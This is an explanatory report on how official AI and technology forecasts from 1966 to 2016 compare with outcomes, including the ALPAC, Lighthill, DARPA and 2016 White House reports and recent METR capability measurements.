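# How Governments Have Forecast AI and Emerging Technologies, and How the Forecasts Fared

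## Kinds of official AI forecast and how to grade them

An official artificial intelligence (AI) forecast is a claim by a government, or a group it appoints, about how AI will develop. AI is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as recognizing a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Since 2016 such forecasts have appeared in White House reports, national strategies, a congressional commission's reports and published intelligence assessments. Governments rely on these forecasts when they set budgets and write rules, so it matters how often they came true.

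Official AI forecasts are hard to grade because a single page of a national strategy may contain a prediction, a promise and a warning, all in the same confident future tense. Each can fail for different reasons.

### Who writes the forecasts

Six kinds of body produce most of these documents.

| Kind of body | Example | Who writes | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency committee | National Science and Technology Council (US) | Officials from many departments | The president, through the White House science office |
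| Advisory board | Defense Science Board; JASON, a group of academic scientists (US) | Outside experts | The office that ordered the study, for which the board does not speak |
| Congressional commission | National Security Commission on AI (US) | Appointed commissioners and a temporary staff | Congress and the president |
| Intelligence body | National Intelligence Council (US) | Professional analysts | The Director of National Intelligence |
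| Foresight unit | Government Office for Science (UK) | Civil servants, with outside experts | The government's chief scientific adviser |
| Technical institute | AI Security Institute (UK) | Researchers who test AI models | The science and technology department |

An interagency committee needs the consent of its departments, so its wording tends to be cautious. Advisory boards can be blunter because the Pentagon is free to ignore them, though some of their members come from the laboratories and companies that would do the work a board recommends. A commission exists to recommend action to Congress, so its predictions usually come with a request. Intelligence analysts often state how confident they are, which helps with grading, but the public versions of their assessments leave out the secret evidence. The technical institutes are newer (Britain set up its own in 2023). Their staff test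 AI models directly and mostly look months ahead, while a foresight unit may look decades ahead.

### Forecasts, targets, warnings and conditional forecasts

Strictly speaking, a forecast is a claim about what will happen by a stated or implied date. Grading it means checking after that date whether the claim came true.

A target is a result that a government commits itself to reach by a date. It implies a forecast that the result is feasible, since the commitment would make little sense otherwise. But officials also set targets to win a budget or to push a reluctant service into action, and they may pick a number they privately doubt. A missed target counts against their technical judgment only if they missed it because the technology wasn't ready, and not because the government cancelled the program. Meeting a target may show more resolve than foresight if the government spent heavily to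 reach it.

Warnings are harder to grade. An agency might warn, for example, that a foreign power will flood an election with fabricated video. Officials and social media companies prepare, and the election passes quietly. Either the warning worked or there was never a threat, and the quiet election alone can't show which. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as whether anyone caught the foreign power trying, or whether countries that ignored the same warning suffered the harm. Without such evidence, the people who gave the warning deserve neither credit nor blame.

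A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if a stated condition holds. The usual official form is "If current trends do not change, a rival will overtake us within ten years," and the people who make such forecasts generally want the trend to change. Once a government changes it, with new spending or new export controls, the condition no longer holds and no outcome can confirm or refute the forecast. A grader can still check whether the trend was real when the forecast was made. Private forecasters use the same form. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) includes a conditional forecast from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. She expects that if AI development goes through a feedback loop of self-improvement, the resulting systems will be able to overpower human civilization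 easily. Her forecast can't be tested until that loop happens.

### The four grades

Four grades cover the claims that one can fairly judge, and the ones too loose to judge:

- right, if the event happened by the date, in the sense its authors meant;
- wrong, if the date passed without the event, or if authors ruled an event out and it happened anyway;
- still open, if the date lies ahead and nothing has settled the matter early;
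- too vague to grade, if no outcome would settle an argument about it.

A conditional forecast gets no grade if its condition was not met, however exact its wording. A warning that people acted on also gets no grade, unless someone can show what would have happened if they had not acted.

To be gradable, a claim needs a defined event, a date and a way to check it. Many claims have only two of the three. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project and is also quoted by Mother Jones, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, in 2027. His forecast has a date but doesn't specify how much faster progress must be for the explosion to have begun. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the AI company OpenAI and was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would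 kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The event and the date are clear enough, but if neither happened in those six months, that would not refute "a reasonable chance". A percentage would have helped, although judging percentages requires scoring many forecasts together.

A way to check is the part of a gradable forecast that outsiders most often lack, and the same is true of claims about the present. METR spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic in 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research there. Its researchers found that benchmark scores (results on standard tests) for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed most of the acceleration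 to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. The finding has a number and a date, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, much as they do with published intelligence assessments.

### A worked example: one-third of the fleet by 2010

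In 2000 the U.S. Congress set two targets, which it called goals, for unmanned weapons in section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001. One-third of the aircraft in the "operational deep strike force" were to be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. Congress reserved $100 million for joint demonstration programs between the military services and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

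Congress also defined its terms. An unmanned system could be autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, so the goals did not require AI. Its operators had to be able to deploy it, give it a new task, recover it and send it out again, which ruled out cruise missiles. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned combat aircraft able to get through fully working enemy air defenses. Unmanned aircraft make up one-third of a fleet when there are half as many of them as crewed aircraft, so 30 would have been enough for a crewed fleet of up to 60.

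By 2010 fewer drones were needed to meet the threshold. The Air Force had retired the F-117 in 2008, leaving about 20 B-2s, so ten qualifying drones would have made up a third. It had none, so the forecast is graded as wrong. The Predators and Reapers then firing missiles over Afghanistan were unmanned and armed, but they didn't meet the definition because they were slow propeller aircraft that could not have survived modern air defenses. The Joint Unmanned Combat Air System was supposed to supply qualifying aircraft, but the Military.com post *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) described it as only a demonstrator. The Pentagon had already ended the joint effort in 2006, and the Navy's successor aircraft, the X-47B, first flew in 2011.

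Signs that the target would be missed were public well before the deadline. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, described a combat-drone program that aimed at field tests by the end of the decade, with combat deployment still years off. Testing would have finished around the law's deadline for drones to make up a third of the fleet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?* reported that a Pentagon roadmap of August 2005 projected that drones would begin doing the work of F-15 and F-16 fighters only in 2020–25, which the magazine still thought surprisingly early. Air combat is a different job from deep strike, so the roadmap is only indirect evidence that the Pentagon was not about to give drones a third of its stealth bombing.

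Congress defined the vehicles in the ground goal as those the Army would acquire through Future Combat Systems, a program to replace much of its armor with a networked family of crewed and robotic machines. The Pentagon cancelled that program in 2009, so the fleet did not exist in 2015 and the unmanned share could not be calculated under the legal definition. On a plain reading, though, this forecast was also wrong, because the Army's tanks and other fighting vehicles in 2015 had crews inside them, and the small robots that soldiers used against roadside bombs were not combat vehicles.

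The two misses reveal less about Congress's technical judgment than the grades suggest. When the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, it gave up the crewed vehicles along with the robots, so trouble with unmanned driving cannot fully explain the cancellation. In the same act, Congress let the Navy plan on delivery of a new crewed destroyer, the DD-21, during fiscal year 2009, but the Navy dropped the design in 2001. American weapons programs in those years ran late or were cancelled whether or not they involved robots, and anyone who sets a date for a military technology is partly forecasting the Pentagon's purchasing.

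### Basic terms and the state of AI in late 2026

Narrow AI is a system for one or a few tasks, such as reading X-rays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the 2016 White House report called "General AI", would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ enough to change a forecast's grade. The Indian Express, for instance, defines it as outperforming humans on most tasks, which requires less breadth but more skill. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all the progress in AI since 2012. Engineers train a neural network, a set of simple calculations arranged in many layers, on large amounts of data to improve its outputs. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then do many language tasks that nobody built it for. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run such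 models.

The time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of how far the models have come. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI system should succeed at a given rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put the best models' 50 percent horizon at about 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recent accounts put the doubling time at four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

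The grade also depends on whose tasks are measured. An official who had predicted "four-hour tasks by 2026" would be right by METR's chart, which reached about 4 hours at 80 percent success in early 2026, but wrong by records from inside Google and OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that at the same success rate the length is about 9 minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is too big for that to explain fully.

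In late 2026, AI systems do best on tasks where a machine can check the answer and worst on tasks where somebody has to judge what is worth doing. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but a single newsletter is weak evidence for so large a claim. OpenAI's own figures, relayed by the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно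 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show its agents (models that carry out many-step work alone) completing 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, though staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI released its latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By the company's count, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model got 62.5 percent of questions right on all five attempts in a test of analysis with real spreadsheets and reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried it, Anthropic's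 Fable 5.2 and four other models on actual work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

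## Official technology forecasts before 2016

Governments were commissioning forecasts of AI long before deep learning. The two best known from that period, one on machine translation in the United States and the other on all AI research in Britain, were pessimistic. Officials ordered both to help them decide what to fund, and much of the funding ended afterwards.

### Two pessimistic reports, 1966 and 1973

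By 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been paying for machine translation for about a decade, largely in the hope of reading Soviet science. That April the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. The committee reported in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no machine had translated general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, explained that the committee counted only translation done without human help.

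The committee found no shortage of human translators. It also found that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, according to a summary by Pangeanic, a translation company. The report's main text is only 34 pages long, but Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, thinks some of its twenty appendices had as much impact, above all an evaluation by the psychologist John Carroll. Carroll had readers rate human and machine translations from Russian for clarity and faithfulness, and the human translations did clearly better.

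American agencies then withdrew most of their support for more than a decade. The field was probably already shrinking, since within months of the report Nelson could find only a few American institutions with projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. Some work continued elsewhere, such as at Wayne State University.

ALPAC's forecast was right. The committee gave no date, but "immediate" can hardly mean more than ten years, and unedited machine translation of general scientific text was still not good enough by 1976. Canada, whose government kept funding research, offers a check on whether the forecast came true only because the agencies cut funding. Researchers in Montreal built a system that translated weather bulletins, which use a tiny vocabulary, but a follow-up for aircraft manuals did so poorly that the government ended it in 1981. The closest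 thing to a counterexample is SYSTRAN, a program the U.S. Air Force installed in 1970, whose rough output analysts used to find out what a Russian paper was about. Good general translation came only with programs that learn from millions of translated sentences, and Google did not move its service to neural networks until 2016. However, the agencies stayed out of the field for much longer than the word "immediate" justified.

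The British report covered a wider field with less evidence. Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics, to help him decide which AI projects to support. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill promised only to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave AI its name, complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many authors he had consulted but no specific papers. The council printed the survey in the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), together with comments from four other scientists, so readers could also see the objections.

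Lighthill divided the field into automation, computer modelling of brains, and building general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He expected automation and brain modelling to prosper by joining neighbouring sciences, and robot building to fail as a link between them. His main technical argument was the "combinatorial explosion", in which each extra step in a problem multiplies the possibilities a program must examine, so a method that works on toy blocks breaks down in a real room. The council cut its support, and serious AI research survived at only a few British universities until the government began the Alvey computing programme in 1983.

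Lighthill's forecast held up well for the rest of the century. Nobody built a general-purpose robot, and the successes came from specialized programs, such as the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The forecast failed after about 2012, when a single method, deep learning, began to do well at vision, speech, translation and games. Lighthill had treated the combinatorial explosion, a weakness of the programs of his day, as a limit on the whole field. The problem was real, but later programs could avoid it. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016, used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth searching.

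### Two optimistic programmes, 1982 and 1983

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, with a ten-year schedule and a budget that came to more than 50 billion yen. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down. They aimed to build machines that could make between 100 million and a billion such deductions a second. In 1981, the planners had listed uses for these machines, including a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would get 90 percent of a text right and leave the rest to people.

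By 1992 the project had roughly met its hardware target, building working parallel computers with hundreds of processors and speeds around the lower end of the target range. It missed its targets for use, as it had no translation system of the kind promised and hardly anyone outside the project wanted the machines. Ordinary commercial computers had become fast and cheap, and the ministry ended up offering the software free to anyone. Japan had neither cancelled the project nor underfunded it, so the missed targets count against the planners' technical judgment. They had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to write down enough rules to cover ordinary language.

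The Americans, worried by the Japanese plan, responded with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, announced in 1983. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years and spent around $1 billion over a decade. It promised to demonstrate a vehicle for the Army that could drive itself across unfamiliar terrain, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

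The Navy benefited most from the 1983 plan, since the Pacific Fleet received software that helped staff work out which ships could replace one that had dropped out. The pilot's assistant ran in simulators and never entered service. In May 1985 the Army's vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. Two years later it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour on a familiar road, but cross-country driving remained very slow, and DARPA stopped the demonstrations in 1988. The plan's forecast of autonomous driving by the early 1990s was wrong. No vehicle covered a tenth of the course in a DARPA desert race in 2004. Five finished the following year, about 15 years later than the plan had forecast.

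### Six technologies for 2025

The National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008) is the best pre-2016 American document for checking forecasts against outcomes, because the period it covers has ended. A contractor, SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, wrote it as background for the council's *Global Trends 2025*, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent official views. SRI's analysts started with 102 candidate technologies and chose the six they thought most likely to strengthen or weaken American power by 2025. They defined "disruptive" broadly, to include any technology that could noticeably change geopolitical, military or economic power, or social cohesion, even temporarily.

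For each technology, they wrote four scenarios, ranging from failure to great success. Most of the numbers come from these scenarios and are not individual forecasts, so the grades below apply to the choice of technology.

| Technology | What SRI's analysts expected or imagined | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biogerontechnology (slowing biological ageing) | Longer gains in life expectancy than the six years already projected for 2050 | U.S. life expectancy 78.4 years in 2023, against 78 in 2005 | Wrong |
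| Energy storage | Batteries, ultracapacitors or hydrogen might end reliance on fossil fuels | Over 20% of new cars sold worldwide in 2024 ran wholly or partly on plug-in batteries | Right |
| Biofuels | From 5% of U.S. transport fuel to enough to help cut petroleum demand by over 35% | About 6% of U.S. transport energy in 2023 | Wrong |
| Clean coal | Coal at nearly two-thirds of U.S. electricity in the best case | About 15% in 2024 | Wrong |
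| Service robotics | A world market for nonindustrial robots that could reach $15 billion by 2015 | About $7 billion in 2015 | Right, for military use only |
| Internet of Things | Internet connections in everyday objects, possibly even food packages and paper | About 18 billion connected devices in 2024 | Right |

The forecasts scored three out of six, and a stricter grader could score them lower. The analysts' most dramatic energy scenario relied on hydrogen, which mostly failed, and progress came from batteries instead. They correctly expected robots to matter most to the military, but by 2015 the market was less than half the size they had thought possible. They also correctly predicted that Internet of Things devices would spread and bring security holes, but the food packages they expected to be connected are still offline.

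The four scenarios in the biofuels row came without probabilities, so someone who read them all in 2008 would not have known which to plan for. In the gloomiest, "Stalled", biofuels reached just 5 percent of American transport fuel by 2025, which is very close to what happened. In another, petroleum demand fell by more than a third. The clean coal forecast has a similar problem, because the analysts argued that either the technology's success or its failure could be disruptive. Clean coal ended up mattering little, and power companies turned to cheap natural gas. The "King Coal" scenario held wind and solar to 10 percent of American electricity, but they passed 15 percent.

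That cheap gas came from shale drilling, the list's strangest omission. Three of the six technologies concerned energy, and SRI's analysts wrote at length about dwindling oil and dependence on unfriendly suppliers. Within about a decade, shale drilling had made the United States the world's largest producer of both oil and gas. The list also omits gene editing with CRISPR, though scientists demonstrated it as a tool only in 2012.

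AI is covered in the robotics chapter rather than separately. There, the National Intelligence Council's contractor judged that "truly intelligent robots are unlikely to emerge by 2025, the key barrier being AI". This was right about robots, but the analysts had assumed that AI would change the world through physical machines, such as home helpers and unmanned vehicles. The large language models that arrived before 2025 had no bodies.

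### What the Pentagon believed in 2012

Four years later, the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's main panel of outside technical advisers, examined the technology much more closely in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). A task force finished collecting information for the report in October 2011 and published it the following July. The task force thought the immediate problem was that the services weren't using what already worked. Automatic take-off and landing, route planning and automatic return after a lost radio link were all proven, but not all drones had them. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The task force estimated that automatic take-off and landing could cut the Predator's operating cost by 30 percent.

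The board criticized roadmaps that ranked machines by "levels of autonomy". A drone might steer itself while a person chooses its target, so it has no single level, and the ranking drew attention away from how people and machines share the work. The board added that there are no fully autonomous systems "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". Its design advice also implied a forecast that autonomy would spread function by function, under supervision, rather than through the sudden arrival of independent machines.

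The board was well informed about the underlying science but did not foresee the rise of many-layered neural networks, which are missing from its survey of learning methods. Its members knew that machine learning had overtaken hand-written software in vision, language and robotics. They judged that computers could recognize well-specified objects under favourable conditions but could interpret activities only to a limited extent. They wanted the Pentagon to spend less on new sensors and more on software for interpreting images, and they noted that specialized graphics processors could speed up that software. In their view, the cost of having people label thousands of training examples held learning back, and they listed several methods that needed fewer labelled examples.

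About three months after publication, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Researchers at the University of Toronto had trained it on two graphics processors and 1.2 million labelled pictures. The board was right about software and chips, but it had been looking for ways to need fewer labels, and the breakthrough came from using far more. The board deserves little blame for this, since most computer-vision researchers were surprised too. It had also warned that autonomy was "still in its infancy" and might advance in unexpected directions, which is true but too vague to grade.

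### Studies of many forecasts at once

Famous documents can't show how often such forecasts come true, because people remember the spectacular ones. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) tried to measure how often they do. They extracted 81 statements about technology from five works, written from 1991 to 2000, about warfare in roughly 2020. The works included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements they felt competent to judge, from 0 for not true at all to 1 for entirely true. A technology counted as having arrived if any developed country had a tested system, a company was selling it, or a military was using it, even as an experiment.

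The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information (sensors, computer networks, cyberattack, command systems) averaged 0.87, and forecasts about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The estimated odds of so large a gap arising by chance were well under 5 percent. A 2002 study by Albright found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in other fields.

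These numbers make the forecasts look better than they should. Kott and Perconti ran the Army's research laboratory and hired no outside judges. They dropped statements that were too vague, and turned "X is possible if research goes well" into "X will exist". They scored the forecasts about two years before the deadline. Most importantly, they counted only what forecasters had predicted, not the technologies they missed, a limitation Kott and Perconti acknowledge. They also set a low bar for success. Most of the scorers whose marks they print gave full credit to the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, although Congress's goal of making a third of the ground fleet unmanned by 2015 had failed completely. Both verdicts are defensible, because a prototype was enough to fulfill the forecast, while Congress's goal required a fleet.

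The scores may be slightly unfair to the physical forecasts. The weapons category, which scored lowest at 0.50, has nine statements, including two contradictory pairs. One author expected laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and another ruled them out. At least one statement in each pair had to be wrong, so the category could have scored at most about 0.78 even if the other five statements had all been right.

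Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins reported much lower accuracy in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013). They checked several hundred published forecasts that each gave a year for an event. They counted a forecast as successful only if its error was within 30 percent of its time span, so an event predicted for ten years ahead had to happen between year seven and year thirteen. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, and only 14 percent of longer ones did.

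Much of the difference between 14 percent and 0.76 comes from how the forecasts were scored. A technology that arrives ten years early is a success under the Army rule but a failure under the stricter one. Fye and her colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while statistical methods such as extending a trend were best at predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to be too early as too late. Only two of the nine features the researchers examined, the method and the time horizon, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts in government documents took more interpretation to score, but they came true about as often as the rest.

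## The White House reports of 2016

The White House published the first major government forecasts of the deep-learning era. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), released in October, surveyed the field and forecast when machines might match people. A companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, set priorities for federal research money. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), released in December, a month before President Obama left office, covered jobs and wages.

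The research plan offers the least to grade, because its drafters mostly listed what the government should fund, such as safety research, shared data sets and better tests of AI systems. They did assume that AI would become more sophisticated and widespread, that its effect on society would grow, and that companies would keep increasing their spending on it. All of that was right, though few people in 2016 would have disagreed. Their assumption that companies would neglect research with no quick payoff is more doubtful, since company laboratories did much of the basic work behind today's language models. The plan also included counts of Chinese papers on deep learning. Officials in the next administration updated it in June 2019, keeping most of the text and adding an eighth strategy on partnerships with companies, according to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a paper from the files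 of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI).

### How officials gathered opinion

In May 2016 the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, announced a series of public workshops and a new interagency subcommittee on machine learning. Twenty departments and agencies sat on the subcommittee, from the CIA to the Social Security Administration, along with seven White House offices. The five workshops ran from May 24 to July 7 in Seattle, Washington, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, and covered subjects such as law, safety and the economy. More than 2,000 people attended.

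OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the public less than a month to send responses of up to 2,000 words. The office received 161 responses, and Felten and Lyons announced the release of all of them in September in *Public Input and Next Steps* (2016). Ed Felten, a computer scientist and deputy chief technology officer, also co-chaired the subcommittee.

The office had asked about law, safety, jobs, research and training, but not about when general AI would arrive. Respondents who brought up timing usually did so to argue that the government should or shouldn't worry. OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the published collection of responses, includes both careful essays and jokes. Daniel Weiss, who described himself as an unemployed armchair political scientist, thought general AI would come "much sooner than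 predicted". Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures-research group, offered scenarios of work in 2050 drawn from surveys of more than 450 experts. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave no date for general AI but correctly predicted that AI failures would become more frequent and more serious.

The professional societies that responded did not expect superhuman AI soon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to keep highly capable AI under control, collected extracts from the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Sven Koenig, responding for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that most experts thought superhuman AI was decades away and might never come. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI),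 wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about its prospects. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, considered general AI unlikely in the near term. FedScoop reported that the Center for Data Innovation asked OSTP to help dispel "alarmist myths" about mass unemployment and human extinction.

### The forecast of "at least decades"

The National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology agreed with the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In the October cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. In December the same two officials and three colleagues called it only "unlikely" and did not explain the change.

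Experts disagreed more than the word "consensus" suggested. The committee wrote in a footnote to that sentence that expert opinion on the arrival date ranged from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future. Elsewhere it cited a survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, and those researchers can hardly have thought arrival by 2036 "very unlikely".

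A poll from the same year fits the committee's view better. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AAAI fellows, a group of eminent researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, and the rest said later or never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. But Etzioni asked about an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is harder to achieve than general AI.

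The committee also knew that such forecasts tend to do badly. It cited one review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and another of 95 AI predictions made from 1950 to 2012, most of which put general AI within the following 20 years. The committee took this history as a warning against optimism, but the coin-flip finding applies equally to a forecast that something won't happen for 20 years.

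The committee's forecast that general AI was decades away can't be judged yet. "Decades" must mean at least two, so the forecast fails only if general AI arrives before October 2036. By late 2026, half of that time had passed and no system had reached general AI. The leading models still fell short of an employee in Hong's trial. An early arrival would refute the committee's own sentence, but not the "very unlikely" in the cover letter.

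The reasoning behind the date has held up worse. The committee wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow from general AI, and that attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems had made little progress over many decades. This was a fair account of the history. The committee explained in a footnote that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, which made it infeasible to extend one solution into something generally useful. That explanation was out of date within about four years. By 2020 a single language model could translate, summarize, answer questions and write simple programs. Its network design came from Google researchers working on translation, one of the committee's examples of narrow AI, so the field had reached this more general system more or less by expanding a narrow solution.

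There were signs of this in 2016, when the committee reported that the success of very large neural networks had surprised some experts and that the best error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen to 3.5 percent by 2015. The claim that every application needs its own method is no longer defensible. But some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think language models will never become general AI, and if they are right, there is still a chasm, only further along than the committee placed it.

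### The milestones

The committee planned for the possibility that it was wrong. At the workshops, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was getting close, and the answers fell into three groups.

| Sign of progress | Example in the 2016 report | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broader, less structured tasks | A robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning | Met for much office work on a computer; no such robot exists |
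| Separate AI methods merge | One method covers applications that used to need several | Met, by large language models |
| Skills transfer between tasks | A model that learned English-to-Spanish translation quickly picks up Chinese-to-French, or Russian poetry | Met, by large language models |

Progress toward the translation milestone came quickly. In November 2016, a month after the report, Google researchers described a system that had learned to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English. It could then translate directly from Japanese to Korean without training on that pair. This was easier than the committee's example, because the system's training had included both languages, but it was the kind of transfer that researchers had told the White House to watch for.

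The committee recommended that the machine-learning subcommittee follow such milestones, update the list as expert opinion changed, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. It also wanted the government to watch for milestones abroad and companies to warn officials when one was near. NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018), from the federal office that coordinates computing research, still names the subcommittee, so it survived the change of president. But it seems never to have published an updated list or a progress report, and it is unclear whether it briefed officials privately. Outsiders did the public tracking instead, starting in 2017 with Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field.

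The milestones were more useful than the forecast. An official who checked the list every year would have seen two of the three signs appear by the early 2020s, and would have had good reason to doubt the forecast of "at least decades" well before ChatGPT's release.

The committee also forecast that if competition pushed commercial laboratories toward secrecy, their progress might become harder to follow and the public might worry more. Competition did push them toward secrecy, and the forecast was right. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, and METR's outside researchers had to accept heavy redactions in their 2026 report on Anthropic.

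### MIRI's praise and Hibbard's objection

The committee's forecast date had little effect on its advice. It argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It advised officials to address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to fund some research on longer-term ones. President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quoted. He thought there was some prudence in watching for signs of general intelligence, and expected later generations to see it coming over "three decades, five decades" and work out what to do.

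MIRI, a likely critic, called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. It was pleased that the White House had discussed the subject at all and had endorsed research on longer-term risks. The committee had also cited a paper on failed AI predictions that MIRI had helped produce. MIRI's own submission had recommended technical safety research and advised against broad regulation, so the two sides wanted similar things at the time. MIRI's praise lends little support to the committee's date for general AI, because an organization that mainly wanted research money could accept a distant date as long as the research started early.

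The sharpest criticism came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written a 2002 book on superintelligent machines. The committee had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials deliberately understated AI's effects to avoid alarming the public, though he offered no evidence.

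Hibbard reasoned that because minds have a physical basis, engineers will eventually build brains as good as human ones, and then better ones. These artificial brains could vary in intelligence as much as buildings vary in size, while human brains are all roughly similar. Rich people could buy more intelligence and use it to get richer, until a few enormous minds made the important decisions in language that ordinary humans couldn't follow. He wanted the government to give the public a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and to search for hidden systems as it searches for nuclear weapons.

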